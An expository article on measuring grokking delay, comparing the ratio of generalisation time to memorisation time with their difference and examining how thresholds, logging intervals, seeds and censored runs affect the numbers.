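# The Ratio of Generalisation Time to Memorisation Time as a Measure of Grokking Delay

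## What grokking is and which two times describe it

Grokking is a pattern in which certain neural networks fit their training data early but start to perform well on unseen data only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*, borrowing a word for deep understanding from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Usually, performance on training data and unseen data improves more or less together, or the network overfits, meaning that it does well on the training data and stays poor on everything else. A grokking run looks like overfitting for a long time, until its performance on unseen data improves.

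The memorisation time, t_mem, is the first training step at which accuracy on the training data reaches a chosen threshold, often 99%. The generalisation time, t_gen, is the first step at which accuracy on unseen data reaches its own threshold.

### The task and the data

Before training, researchers split the available examples into a training set and a test set, which many papers call a "validation set". The network learns from the training set, and researchers use the test set only to check whether what it learned carries over. Accuracy is the share of a set's examples for which the network's top answer is correct. Each run produces two accuracy curves, one per set, plotted against steps or epochs. A step is one update of the network's weights, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Some experiments use the entire training set for every update, which makes a step and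 an epoch the same.

The standard task is addition modulo a prime p, which is clock arithmetic: five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 97 the clock has 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. The network learns from some of them and the rest form the test set. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, so the job resembles filling in the blanks of a very large Sudoku. Blind guessing gets about 1% right. (The prime matters mainly for division, which the same papers also use: with a prime modulus it is possible to divide by every number except 0.)

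*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example using addition modulo 5, with the training sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these three sums has perfect training accuracy but no answer for 2 + 4. A network that has learned the rule answers 1. Training accuracy is the same for both, so only the held-out sums can distinguish them. Those sums come from the same finite table as the training sums, so a poor test score can't be attributed to a different kind of test data.

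### The settings that matter

Most of the experiments on the delay vary a handful of training settings. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, write a single training step in a form that shows two of them at once. Leaving out a term for random noise, it reads:

new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights − η × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the network's error on the training set rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of that correction. Weight decay, λ, shrinks every weight at each step, regardless of the gradient. With the common values η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient updates keep offsetting the shrinkage. Training with weight decay therefore favours both correct answers and small weights. *Do Machine Learning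 Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) explains its small models' eventual switch to the general rule by the tension between these two pressures.

The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, and V is the sum of squares.

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The line above is gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a random portion of the data. Most transformer experiments on grokking use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Pruning removes a fraction k of the network's weights, which changes the network itself rather than how it learns.

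### One run from start to finish

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small two-layer network on addition modulo 97. They trained it on 1,882 sums, 20% of the addition table, and held out the other 7,527. They used SGD with momentum (each update carries over part of the previous one), with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.002.

By step 1,000, which is t_mem, the network had every training sum right. Test accuracy was about 20% at this point and stayed there for thousands of steps. Then it climbed steeply and crossed 99% at step 33,000, which is t_gen. Roughly 97% of the steps up to t_gen therefore came after the network had memorised its training set. Manir and Rupa continued the run to step 400,000, where test accuracy was 99.35%.

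It is a fairly clean example, with two caveats. Manir and Rupa describe the plateau as near chance, but 20% is about twenty times what guessing would achieve, so the network had already learned something that carried over to sums it had never seen. Their table of results by network depth also lists what appears to be the same run with times of 2,000 and 34,000. Every time in that table is a multiple of 2,000, so the discrepancy probably comes from how often they checked the accuracy. The difference between the two times is 32,000 in both cases, but their ratio drops from 33 to 17.

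t_gen also varies widely with a run's seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights. With three other seeds, the same network reached t_gen at 22,000, 28,000 and 212,000 steps, and with a fourth it still had not reached it when the run ended at 400,000.

### The first report

Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on tables for a dozen operations, including addition, division and the composition of permutations. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding those that encode the input symbols. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level, and improved very little before step 100,000.

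People tend to remember that gap of roughly a thousandfold, but it is an extreme case by design. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay and raised the step budget to a million for this experiment to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used AdamW with λ = 1 and stopped at 100,000 steps.

Their finding about the training fraction, the share of all examples used for training, comes closer to a measurement of the delay. On the task of combining permutations of five objects, with a training fraction of around 25% to 30%, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the whole table, going from 30% down to 25% would multiply t_gen by between five and eight. Meanwhile, t_mem stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell slightly, so the longer delay came almost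 entirely from the increase in t_gen. With plenty of data, the training and test curves moved more or less together and there was almost no delay.

On the same permutation task, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes tested, such as adding noise or altering the learning rate. But this result concerns how much data the network needs to generalise within 100,000 steps, so it bears only indirectly on how long the delay lasts.

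Later runs on the same modulus show how unusual the original figure was. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, and Truong and colleagues both trained transformers on half of the addition table:

| Run (modulus 97) | Training fraction | Optimiser | t_mem | t_gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, division | 50% | Adam, no weight decay | under 1,000 | near 1,000,000 |
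| Manir and Rupa, addition | 20% | SGD with momentum | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Notsawo and colleagues, addition | 50% | AdamW | under 300 | about 7,000 |
| Truong and colleagues, addition, first of ten seeds | 50% | AdamW | 800 | 1,800 |

The four runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one setting, but t_mem is at most about 1,000 in all of them, while t_gen ranges from 1,800 to nearly a million.

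Grokking can also disappear, depending on the weight decay. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand small networks on a simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. Networks with too little weight decay overfitted and never generalised. Those with more generalised late. At still higher values, networks learned the general rule without a delay, until the weight decay was so high that they learned nothing.

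### What "memorisation" means here

The name "memorisation time" implies that up to t_gen the network has only stored its training answers one by one, which the measurement does not show. Networks of this kind can store answers. When Power and colleagues replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy. But this does not settle whether storing is all that happens on the plateau.

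In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. They analysed the trained network and found that it places the numbers on a circle and adds them as rotations. They then removed the components of this method from the network's outputs at different points in training and measured how much worse its answers on the training set became.

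For the first 1,400 epochs, the training error fell with or without those components, which fits a network that is storing answers. From about epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary training and test errors hardly moved, but the training error without those components rose steadily. During these roughly 8,000 epochs, which look like memorisation on the accuracy curves, the network was gradually shifting from stored answers to the general circle method. Test error dropped only in the last phase, as weight decay removed what was left of the stored answers.

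Two recent papers weaken the link further. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model simple enough to solve on paper, in which one input feature determines the answer and all the others are noise. They treat high training accuracy, learning the useful feature and high test accuracy as three separate events. The model can learn the useful feature almost completely and still miss a test accuracy target, because the weights it put on the noise have not shrunk enough. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a late, abrupt closing of the gap between training and test error in a setting with no memorising solution.

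Memorisation, as measured here, means only that training accuracy is high while test accuracy is low. The memorisation time, t_mem, does not show what the network is doing internally during that period.

### Why put a number on the delay

"Long after" has no agreed cut-off. Zhao reserves the word grokking for runs in which t_gen is much larger than t_mem, while Notsawo and colleagues, for simplicity, apply it to every run that generalises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a large set of experiments on modular division, found a positive delay in 13,407 runs and a delay of zero in 3,583, with 370 unresolved. A number makes it possible to compare these runs, whereas a yes-or-no label would not distinguish a delay of a few steps from one of a million.

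Measuring the delay as a number also makes explanations of grokking easier to test than describing the shape of the curves does. Truong and colleagues hold that weight decay has to shrink the weights from a large, memorising solution to a smaller, general one, and they derive from this how the delay should change with η, λ and the weight norm. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove bounds on the delay in terms of the training settings for ridge regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Gning and Dohmatob get a delay without weight decay, because the useful feature is faint and the model is slow to learn it. All of these accounts can produce similar curves, with one rising early and another rising late, so telling them apart requires changing a setting and measuring how much the delay changes.

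A researcher who sees a flat test curve may want to know whether to keep training. Truong and colleagues estimate the remaining delay at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of about 35%, and propose using the estimate to decide when to stop a run.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) lists several methods for speeding up grokking, including amplifying parts of the gradient, copying the input layer from a weaker network, and "lottery ticket" approaches, which rely on pruning. Manir and Rupa cite a speed-up of more than fifty times for one method, which amplifies the slowly varying part of the gradient. Such a figure could refer to t_gen alone, to the difference between t_gen and t_mem, or to their ratio. A method that also makes the network fit its training data sooner will score differently on each measure.

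## Reading the two times from training curves

To read t_mem and t_gen off the accuracy curves, researchers have to decide where to set the thresholds, how often to check the accuracy, and how to treat runs whose test accuracy never reaches the threshold. These decisions can shift a recorded time by tens to thousands of steps. A shift of a few hundred steps hardly matters for a t_gen of 30,000, but the same shift in t_mem can halve or double the ratio τ = t_gen / t_mem while barely changing the difference t_gen − t_mem.

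### Choosing the thresholds

There is no standard threshold. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, measure the delay by τ and use 95% for both curves on modular arithmetic. Manir and Rupa use 99% for both. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, uses 99% for training accuracy and 95% for test accuracy. Lower thresholds make sense on tasks that networks don't master completely. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses 80% for both curves on a two-way test of grammar, where guessing gets 50%. (Confusingly, that paper writes τ for the threshold.)

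Notsawo and colleagues define four times. Their t₂ and t₄ are the first steps at which training and validation accuracy reach 100%, and the delay is t₄ − t₂. Their t₁ and t₃ are the first steps at which these accuracies rise above 0%. Recording the start of the rise is useful because a long flat stretch with a sudden jump can have the same t_gen as a slow climb. But "above 0%", taken literally, doesn't mark the start of the climb. A network that guesses at random on addition modulo 97 gets about 1% right, so on a test set of thousands of sums it would almost certainly pass t₃ at the first check. The threshold for t₃ needs to be somewhat above chance.

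A threshold of 100% is also very strict. Manir and Rupa's example run is a textbook case of grokking, but it would have no t_gen under this rule because it ended at 99.35% accuracy, with about 49 wrong answers out of 7,527.

Unequal thresholds cause a different problem, because they can move τ away from 1 even when there is no delay. Suppose that a network's training and test accuracy rise together, both reaching 95% at step 900 and 99% at step 1,000. Equal thresholds correctly give τ = 1. With thresholds of 99% for training and 95% for test accuracy, τ is 900 / 1,000 = 0.9, as if the network had generalised before it memorised. Swapping the two thresholds gives 1.11, which implies a delay that doesn't exist. Raising the training threshold makes t_mem later and lowering the test threshold makes t_gen earlier, and both changes shrink τ.

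*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* deliberately uses a lower threshold for validation accuracy (98%) than for training accuracy (99%). In some runs, validation accuracy stayed above 98% for many epochs before it matched training accuracy, and the researchers did not want to count those runs as grokking. They also set any negative delay to zero. These choices are reasonable for deciding whether a network groks at all, but they make the size of the delay harder to compare with other papers.

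The same paper also defines a T_mem, which is different from the t_mem used here. It is the number of epochs a network needs to fit random answers that carry as much information as the real training set. Random answers leave no rule for the network to find, so T_mem is meant to measure memorisation on its own. Dividing the paper's T_gen by its T_mem does not give τ, because the two times come from separate training runs.

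### Accuracy or loss

t_mem doesn't have to come from accuracy. Training works by reducing the loss, a score that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers, and the loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, a different paper from the one on norm separation, tried both definitions. Their usual t_mem is the first step with at least 99% training accuracy, and the alternative is the first step with a training loss below 0.01. For small transformers on modular addition, the two differed by a median of 80 steps, and the middle half of the differences ran from 60 to 200. (Another appendix of the same paper puts the difference at no more than 20 steps, which is hard to square with this.)

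For their own purposes the choice hardly mattered. They were estimating how fast the weights shrink after memorisation, and that estimate changed by no more than 5%. The ratio is much more sensitive. In one of their experiments, t_mem was about 200 steps and t_gen about 3,000. A loss of 0.01 means giving the right answer a probability of about 99%, so it will usually come later than 99% accuracy. If t_mem moved later by the amounts they report, the two measures would change as follows:

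| Shift in t_mem | t_mem | Delay difference | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 2,800 | 15.0 |
| 20 steps | 220 | 2,780 | 13.6 |
| 80 steps | 280 | 2,720 | 10.7 |
| 200 steps | 400 | 2,600 | 7.5 |

Increasing t_mem by 80 steps reduces the difference by 3% and the ratio by 29%. For a network that memorises at step 2,000, the same increase would reduce the ratio by only about 4%. So the definition of t_mem affects the ratio most for networks that memorise quickly.

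### Crossings that do not last

Accuracy curves fluctuate, so the first crossing of the threshold may be a brief spike. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) counts a crossing only if test accuracy is at least 98% for three checks in a row, because at high learning rates accuracy can swing above and below the threshold without settling. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) similarly requires the next three checks after the crossing to be at or above the threshold. These rules make the recorded time later when the curve is jagged and have no effect when it is smooth.

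Even a well-established crossing may not be permanent. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained 50 two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic for 50,000 epochs each, even if they had already generalised. Of these, 25 were standard networks and 25 had several modifications, including one that holds the network's internal signals at a fixed length. All 50 went above 95% test accuracy at some point. Of the standard networks, 22 later dropped back to 95% or lower at one or more checks, but 23 were above 95% at the end. The modified networks crossed much earlier and only 7 dropped back, but only 20 finished above the threshold.

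Hampton and colleagues chose the first crossing as their outcome in advance and examined relapses only after seeing the final results, so the comparison between the two designs is tentative. But the relapses are clear in the records, and stopping each run at its first crossing would have hidden them all. t_gen is the time at which a network first generalises, and the network may relapse afterwards.

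### How often to check the accuracy

Researchers usually check accuracy at intervals, because testing a network on thousands of examples takes time. A recorded crossing is therefore late by up to one interval. If Δ is the interval, the true difference lies within Δ of the recorded difference, in either direction. For the ratio, the limits are:

(t_gen − Δ) / t_mem < true τ < t_gen / (t_mem − Δ)

Truong and colleagues checked accuracy every 20 steps. With recorded times of 200 and 3,000, the true τ would be between 14.9 and 16.7, which is good enough for most purposes. Manir and Rupa recorded accuracy every 2,000 steps in at least one experiment. If the recorded t_mem is also 2,000, the right-hand side of the formula divides by zero. The network could have memorised at any point in the first 2,000 steps, so τ has no upper limit.

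This is probably why the paper's example run seems to have a ratio of 33 in one experiment and 17 in another. The two experiments match in every setting the paper gives, including network width, optimiser settings, data split and seed. Rounding the first pair of times, 1,000 and 33,000, up to the next multiple of 2,000 gives exactly the second pair, 2,000 and 34,000.

Coarse logging is the likely cause, but this is not established. Manir and Rupa state the 2,000-step interval only for a later experiment on weight norms. They also ran the first experiment on a different graphics card from several of the others, which can change a run slightly. The figure of 33 may not be correct either. If they checked every 1,000 steps in the first experiment, as the round numbers suggest, the network could have memorised at any point in the first 1,000 steps, and τ could be anything above 32.

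Their transformer runs show how this can distort a comparison between seeds. One seed has a memorisation time of 4,000 steps and a generalisation time of 36,000, and another has times of 2,000 and 32,000. The differences are similar, at 32,000 and 30,000, but the ratios are 9 and 16. Yet the two networks might have memorised only 20 steps apart, the first at step 2,010 and the second at step 1,990.

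Hampton and colleagues checked each run every 200 epochs. Their fastest designs generalised after 600 to 800 epochs on average, three or four checks into the run, so the researchers interpreted differences among these designs only as far as the 200-epoch spacing allowed.

Checking often at the start and less often later solves this problem with little extra computation. If each check comes when the step count has grown by 2% since the last one, every recorded time is at most about 2% late, and τ is accurate to about 2%. With a fixed interval, most checks fall on the long plateau, where little happens, and very few fall on the short stretch that determines t_mem.

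### Fitting a curve instead

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, replace the threshold with a fitted curve. They assume that training and test accuracy both follow the same S shape, which they write as:

accuracy at time t = a × erf(s × (t − t*)) + b

Here erf is the error function, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. The constants a and b stretch and shift it so that it runs from the starting accuracy to the final accuracy. The constant s sets how steep the rise is, and t* is the time at which the curve is halfway up. The two accuracy curves share a and b, but each has its own s and t*. The two values of t* replace t_mem and t_gen, and Miller and colleagues combine them into a relative grokking gap, τ − 1.

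Here a is half the accuracy range and b is the midpoint. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, both are ½. For deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, where guessing gets 50%, a is ¼ and b is ¾. Miller and colleagues used these values, which are correct, but the general formula printed in their paper gives different ones, which looks like a mistake.

The midpoint was chosen because the curve is steepest and the fit is best there. The fit uses many points, so one noisy measurement has little influence. A bad fit is also a sign that the assumptions don't hold.

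For a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and follows the formula exactly, accuracy reaches the usual thresholds of 95% and 99% at t* + 1.16/s and t* + 1.64/s, where t* is the midpoint. These three times nearly coincide when the rise is steep (large s) and spread out as it becomes more gradual. Miller and colleagues found that larger relative gaps went with more gradual rises in test accuracy, both in a linear model that can be solved analytically and in a small network whose delay they lengthened by adding random bits to its inputs. So the choice of test threshold probably moves t_gen by the most steps in the runs with the longest delays.

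The assumptions don't always hold. In the example run from Manir and Rupa, test accuracy sat at about 20% before its late climb, whereas training accuracy started near 1%. The two curves therefore can't share a and b, and the midpoint of the late climb is about 60% rather than 50%. Miller and colleagues note that the method needs extending to cases where training accuracy jumps immediately. Curve fitting handles noise well, but if training accuracy goes from chance to nearly 100% between two checks, there are no points on the slope to fit, and the fitted t_mem is as uncertain as one read from a threshold crossing.

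### Repeating runs with other seeds

Even with perfect measurement, the two times vary between seeds. Minegishi and colleagues used three seeds for their main comparisons, and Manir and Rupa used three to five in most of theirs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses ten for each combination of model size and prime, and reports the smallest of the ten delays. The minimum suits the paper's aim of finding the model size at which every seed shows a delay, but it underestimates the typical delay.

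Kataria chose breadth instead, with one seed for each of 384 configurations. The networks had two hidden layers with 128, 256 or 512 units each, and they learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria combined these with four values each of three settings:

- training fraction D: 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%
- learning rate η: 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03
- weight decay λ: 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3

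All runs used AdamW, with the whole training set in every update and a limit of 150,000 steps. Training diverged in 28 runs, at high learning rates and low weight decay. Of the other 356 runs, 297 generalised and 59 did not.

Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each to check how unreliable a single-seed result could be. The median coefficient of variation of t_gen (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 8%. The text gives the maximum as 18%, for a configuration with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001. But the table does not include that configuration, and its largest value is 68%, for a division network with λ = 3 and η = 0.01 that generalised with four of its five seeds.

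For networks that generalise within a few hundred steps, these percentages are a poor measure of variation due to chance. The 68% comes from a mean of 350 steps and a standard deviation of 238, which four times of 200, 200, 300 and 700 steps would produce. The averages in the table suggest that Kataria checked accuracy every 100 steps, so the runs may have been only a few checks apart. Another network has a variation of 0% because its recorded time was 300 steps with all five seeds, which more likely reflects coarse checking than identical runs.

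The slow configurations are more informative. The two slowest in the table took 11,060 steps (with a variation of 13.6%) and 13,120 steps on average, and all ten of their runs generalised. The table doesn't establish what happens at λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, where, according to Kataria, whether a network generalises within the limit can depend on the seed.

The 8% figure also doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Truong and colleagues report about 20% variation in t_gen for their main setting. For Manir and Rupa's two-layer network, the standard deviation of the delay (85,536 steps) was larger than the mean (72,000). One seed per configuration is acceptable for estimating a trend across 297 runs, because much of the random variation averages out, but it is a weak basis for estimating τ for any single configuration.

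### Runs that never reach the threshold

A run that ends before test accuracy reaches the threshold is censored, meaning its t_gen is unknown but longer than the step budget. Many papers leave such runs out of their averages, which makes the averages too low because these are the slowest runs.

In Hampton and colleagues' experiments, for example, only 8 of 25 standard one-layer networks generalised within 50,000 epochs, and those 8 took 37,350 epochs on average. Counting each of the other 17 as if it had generalised at epoch 50,000 raises the average to 45,952 epochs, a figure known as a restricted mean. This is still an underestimate, because those 17 networks would have needed more than 50,000 epochs, if they had generalised at all.

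Leaving out censored runs can even reverse a comparison. Manir and Rupa exclude them from their means, though they do report how many there were. They trained five networks with two layers and five with eight layers (the deeper ones were also wider and had extra connections to stabilise training), for up to 400,000 steps. Their tables give enough detail to work out the alternatives:

| Network | Generalised | Mean delay, successful runs only | Mean delay, failed runs counted at step 400,000 | Median delay, all five runs |
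|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 4 of 5 | 72,000 | 137,200 | 32,000 |
| Eight layers | 3 of 5 | 33,333 | 179,200 | 48,000 |

The eight-layer networks look twice as fast when only successful runs are counted, but slower on both the mean and the median when all five runs are included. Five seeds are too few to say which design is faster, but the published means are misleading. The median is convenient here because we can calculate it without guessing about the censored runs, as long as more than half of the runs generalise. This is also true of the median of τ.

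Censoring can also distort a fitted trend. Kataria fits a power law for t_gen to the 297 runs that generalised. Fewer than 60% of runs generalised at λ = 0.1, compared with nearly all at λ = 1 and above. The fit therefore includes only the faster runs at low weight decay, so it probably understates how much weight decay shortens t_gen.

Survival analysis can include censored runs. Kataria fitted a Weibull survival model to all 356 completed runs, marking the 59 failures as "longer than 150,000 steps". The model ranked pairs of runs correctly 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and each setting moved t_gen in the same direction as in the main fit. This is only partly reassuring, because the concern is the size of the effects rather than their direction.

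The model has a shape parameter of 1.4. A value above 1 means that the longer a network has trained without generalising, the more likely it is to generalise at the next step. Kataria takes this as a sign that the transition speeds up once it has begun. But the model uses only the time of the crossing, so it can't show how fast accuracy rises around it.

The choice of threshold matters here too, because it decides which runs count as censored. Kataria repeated the main fit with four different test thresholds. Each exponent in the table gives the power of that setting to which t_gen is proportional, so a more negative number means a stronger shortening effect:

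| Test threshold | Runs that generalised | Width | Training fraction D | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 301 | −0.28 | −2.15 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 300 | −0.29 | −2.05 | −0.48 | −0.61 |
| 95% | 297 | −0.27 | −2.04 | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| 99% | 287 | −0.19 | −1.88 | −0.53 | −0.68 |

Fourteen runs reached 85% but not 99% within the limit. The exponents change only modestly with the threshold. Doubling the weight decay divides t_gen by 1.52 at the lowest threshold and by 1.60 at the highest, while doubling the training fraction divides it by 4.4 and 3.7, respectively. The effect of width varies most but is small at every threshold. The main trends in t_gen therefore don't depend on the choice of 95%. This check doesn't cover τ, because the fits are to t_gen alone.

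The step budget for a run can depend on when researchers expect it to generalise. Notsawo and colleagues first estimated how t_gen depends on the training fraction, using settings known to produce grokking. With other settings, they could then stop a run that had not generalised 1,000 steps after the predicted time. This saves a lot of computing, but it can count a setting as a failure when it is only slower than the reference. They point out that a stopped run might still have generalised later.

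Selecting runs can also make the delay look longer than it usually is. For its main analysis, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* keeps only runs with a long plateau, a quick jump and a final test accuracy of at least 95%. Out of 1,000 runs on one task, 177 reached that accuracy and 105 met all three conditions. These runs are useful for studying the jump, but their average delay isn't an estimate of the typical delay, because only runs with a long delay were included.

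Finally, some runs have no t_mem either. All five of the four-layer networks that Manir and Rupa trained in their depth experiment count as "did not grok", and the table gives no memorisation time for them. Discussing the same settings in a later experiment, they conclude that weight decay was too strong for the network to memorise its training set. Without t_mem, the delay has no starting point and τ is undefined, so such a run is neither a case of very long delay nor censored in the usual sense.

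## Turning two times into one number

Researchers combine t_mem and t_gen in three main ways:

- the delay difference, t_gen − t_mem, in steps or epochs
- the delay ratio, τ = t_gen / t_mem, which has no unit
- the relative grokking gap, m = (t_gen − t_mem) / t_mem, which has no unit either

The last two carry the same information. Splitting the fraction in the definition of m gives

m = t_gen / t_mem − t_mem / t_mem = τ − 1

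A network that generalises at the same step as it memorises has a difference of 0, τ = 1 and m = 0. One that needs twenty times as many steps to generalise as to memorise has τ = 20 and m = 19. This case is easy to confuse with a delay twenty times as long as the memorisation time, which gives τ = 21 and m = 20.

The difference is more common. Manir and Rupa, Notsawo and colleagues, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* all use it. Minegishi and colleagues use τ, and Miller and colleagues use m.

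### Why divide by the memorisation time

Minegishi and colleagues prune a network that has already generalised, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and train this smaller network (a grokked ticket) again. It generalises much sooner than the full network. The ratio of generalisation time to memorisation time falls as well as the difference, so they conclude that the improvement is "not just a matter of faster learning". If the ticket learned everything faster by the same factor, including the training set, the difference would fall but the ratio would stay the same.

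Miller and colleagues wanted to compare test accuracy across tasks and network designs. They argue that measuring it relative to training accuracy keeps the comparison from depending on the overall timescale or difficulty of learning. A delay of 5,000 steps seems long if the network memorised its training set in 100 steps, but short if memorising it took 50,000.

Both arguments rely on the same property. Suppose that some change multiplies both times by a factor c. Then:

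new τ = (c × t_gen) / (c × t_mem) = old τ

new difference = c × t_gen − c × t_mem = c × old difference

Units cancel for the same reason. If an epoch consists of 10 steps, a run with times of 500 and 10,000 steps has times of 50 and 1,000 epochs. τ is 20 either way, while the difference is 9,500 steps or 950 epochs. This helps when comparing papers that count in different units. (It doesn't make batch size irrelevant, because using smaller batches changes the training itself as well as the number of steps in an epoch.)

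In at least one model, changing the learning rate η rescales both times by exactly the same factor. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model to imitate another linear model and solved its training analytically. In their simplest version, without weight decay and with very small steps, training time appears in the formulas for both losses only multiplied by η. Doubling η therefore halves t_mem, t_gen and the difference between them, but leaves τ unchanged. Xu and colleagues get a similar result for ridge regression. Their bounds on both times have η in the denominator, so η cancels in the ratio of the bounds.

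Adding the same number of steps to both times leaves their difference unchanged but pulls τ towards 1. If a run with times of 500 and 10,000 began with an extra 500 steps in which the network learned nothing, the times would become 1,000 and 10,500, and τ would drop from 20 to 10.5, although nothing after memorisation had changed. So τ only makes sense if step 0 is a meaningful starting point, as it is for a network with random starting weights. It's much less clear where to start counting for a network that has already been trained on something else.

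The linear model shows that this can matter. An answer there counts as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε, and the two times are those at which about 95% of answers are correct. For very small ε, Levi and colleagues derive

t_gen − t_mem ≈ log(1 / (1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where r is the number of input dimensions per training example. The tolerance doesn't appear in this formula. It does affect each time separately, because a stricter tolerance takes longer to meet on both sets. With r = 0.9 and η = 0.01, their approximations for the two losses give these values:

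| Tolerance ε | Difference | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 50,000 steps | about 1.5 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 54,000 steps | about 1.2 |

The training is identical in both rows and only the marking is stricter. The difference hardly changes, but m falls by more than half. τ is therefore insensitive to difficulty only when difficulty multiplies the two times by a similar factor. If difficulty adds a similar number of steps to each, the difference is more stable.

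### Four invented runs

| Run | t_mem | t_gen | Difference | τ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 20 | 19 |
| B | 250 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 20 | 19 |
| C | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 1,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 15 | 14 |

Run B is run A at double speed, so the two runs have the same ratio, and τ alone would not show that B generalises in half the time. Reporting only the difference between the memorisation and generalisation times might suggest that B is faster only at leaving the plateau, when every part of the run is faster.

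Run C's ratio is half of run A's because C takes longer to memorise, although both generalise at the same step. This can also happen in practice. Minegishi and colleagues' pruned networks memorise later at higher pruning rates, so part of any fall in their τ could come from the longer memorisation time.

Run D is less delayed than run A according to τ but more delayed according to the difference, and it generalises 5,000 steps later. Since τ = 1 + difference / t_mem, the two measures can order runs differently only if the runs memorise at different steps.

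Many grokking plots have a logarithmic time axis, on which the distance between t_mem and t_gen is log t_gen − log t_mem = log τ. The plateaus of A and B look equally wide on such a plot because their ratios are equal, while on an ordinary axis B's is half as wide as A's. Anyone who judges the delay by eye from a logarithmic plot is therefore judging τ.

Logarithms also make it easy to see where a change in τ came from. The factor by which τ changes is the factor for t_gen divided by the factor for t_mem. From A to D, t_gen grows by a factor of 1.5 and t_mem by a factor of 2, so τ changes by a factor of 0.75. From A to C, t_gen stays the same and t_mem doubles, so τ halves entirely because of slower memorisation.

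For these reasons, a paper that reports τ should also report both times. For a single run, τ and one of the times would be enough to calculate the other. This doesn't work for averages over seeds, because the average τ multiplied by the average t_mem is generally not the average t_gen.

### Is the memorisation time a fair yardstick?

Dividing by t_mem corrects for the difficulty of learning only if t_mem measures that difficulty. t_mem measures how long a network takes to fit one particular training set. If the network is already learning the general rule during that time, t_mem partly reflects how easy the rule is to learn.

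For example, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, trained small transformers to fill in a score table that biologists use to align DNA sequences. The input was two strings of five letters, and the output was a table of 36 numbers, which counted as correct only if every number was right. They varied the size of the training set and recorded when training and validation accuracy first reached various thresholds, up to 98%, within 50,000 updates.

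As the training set grew from the smaller sizes, the training and validation crossings moved closer together, which is the usual effect of more data and brings τ towards 1. At the largest sizes, the crossings stayed close together but both came increasingly late. These networks had almost no delay by either τ or the difference, but they generalised more slowly than networks trained on fewer examples. Both measures only compare the two times, so t_gen has to be reported as well.

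So and colleagues also found a range of sizes in which adding examples made the network reach 98% training accuracy sooner. Their explanation is that a partly learned rule gets some of the training answers right, which leaves fewer to memorise. They tested this by attaching four random bits to each table. No rule predicts these bits, so the network could only memorise them. With large training sets, the network fitted the tables before the random bits, although the bits were much shorter. This supports their explanation, but they treat the random bits as a point of reference, not as an exact measure of how much of each table the network had stored.

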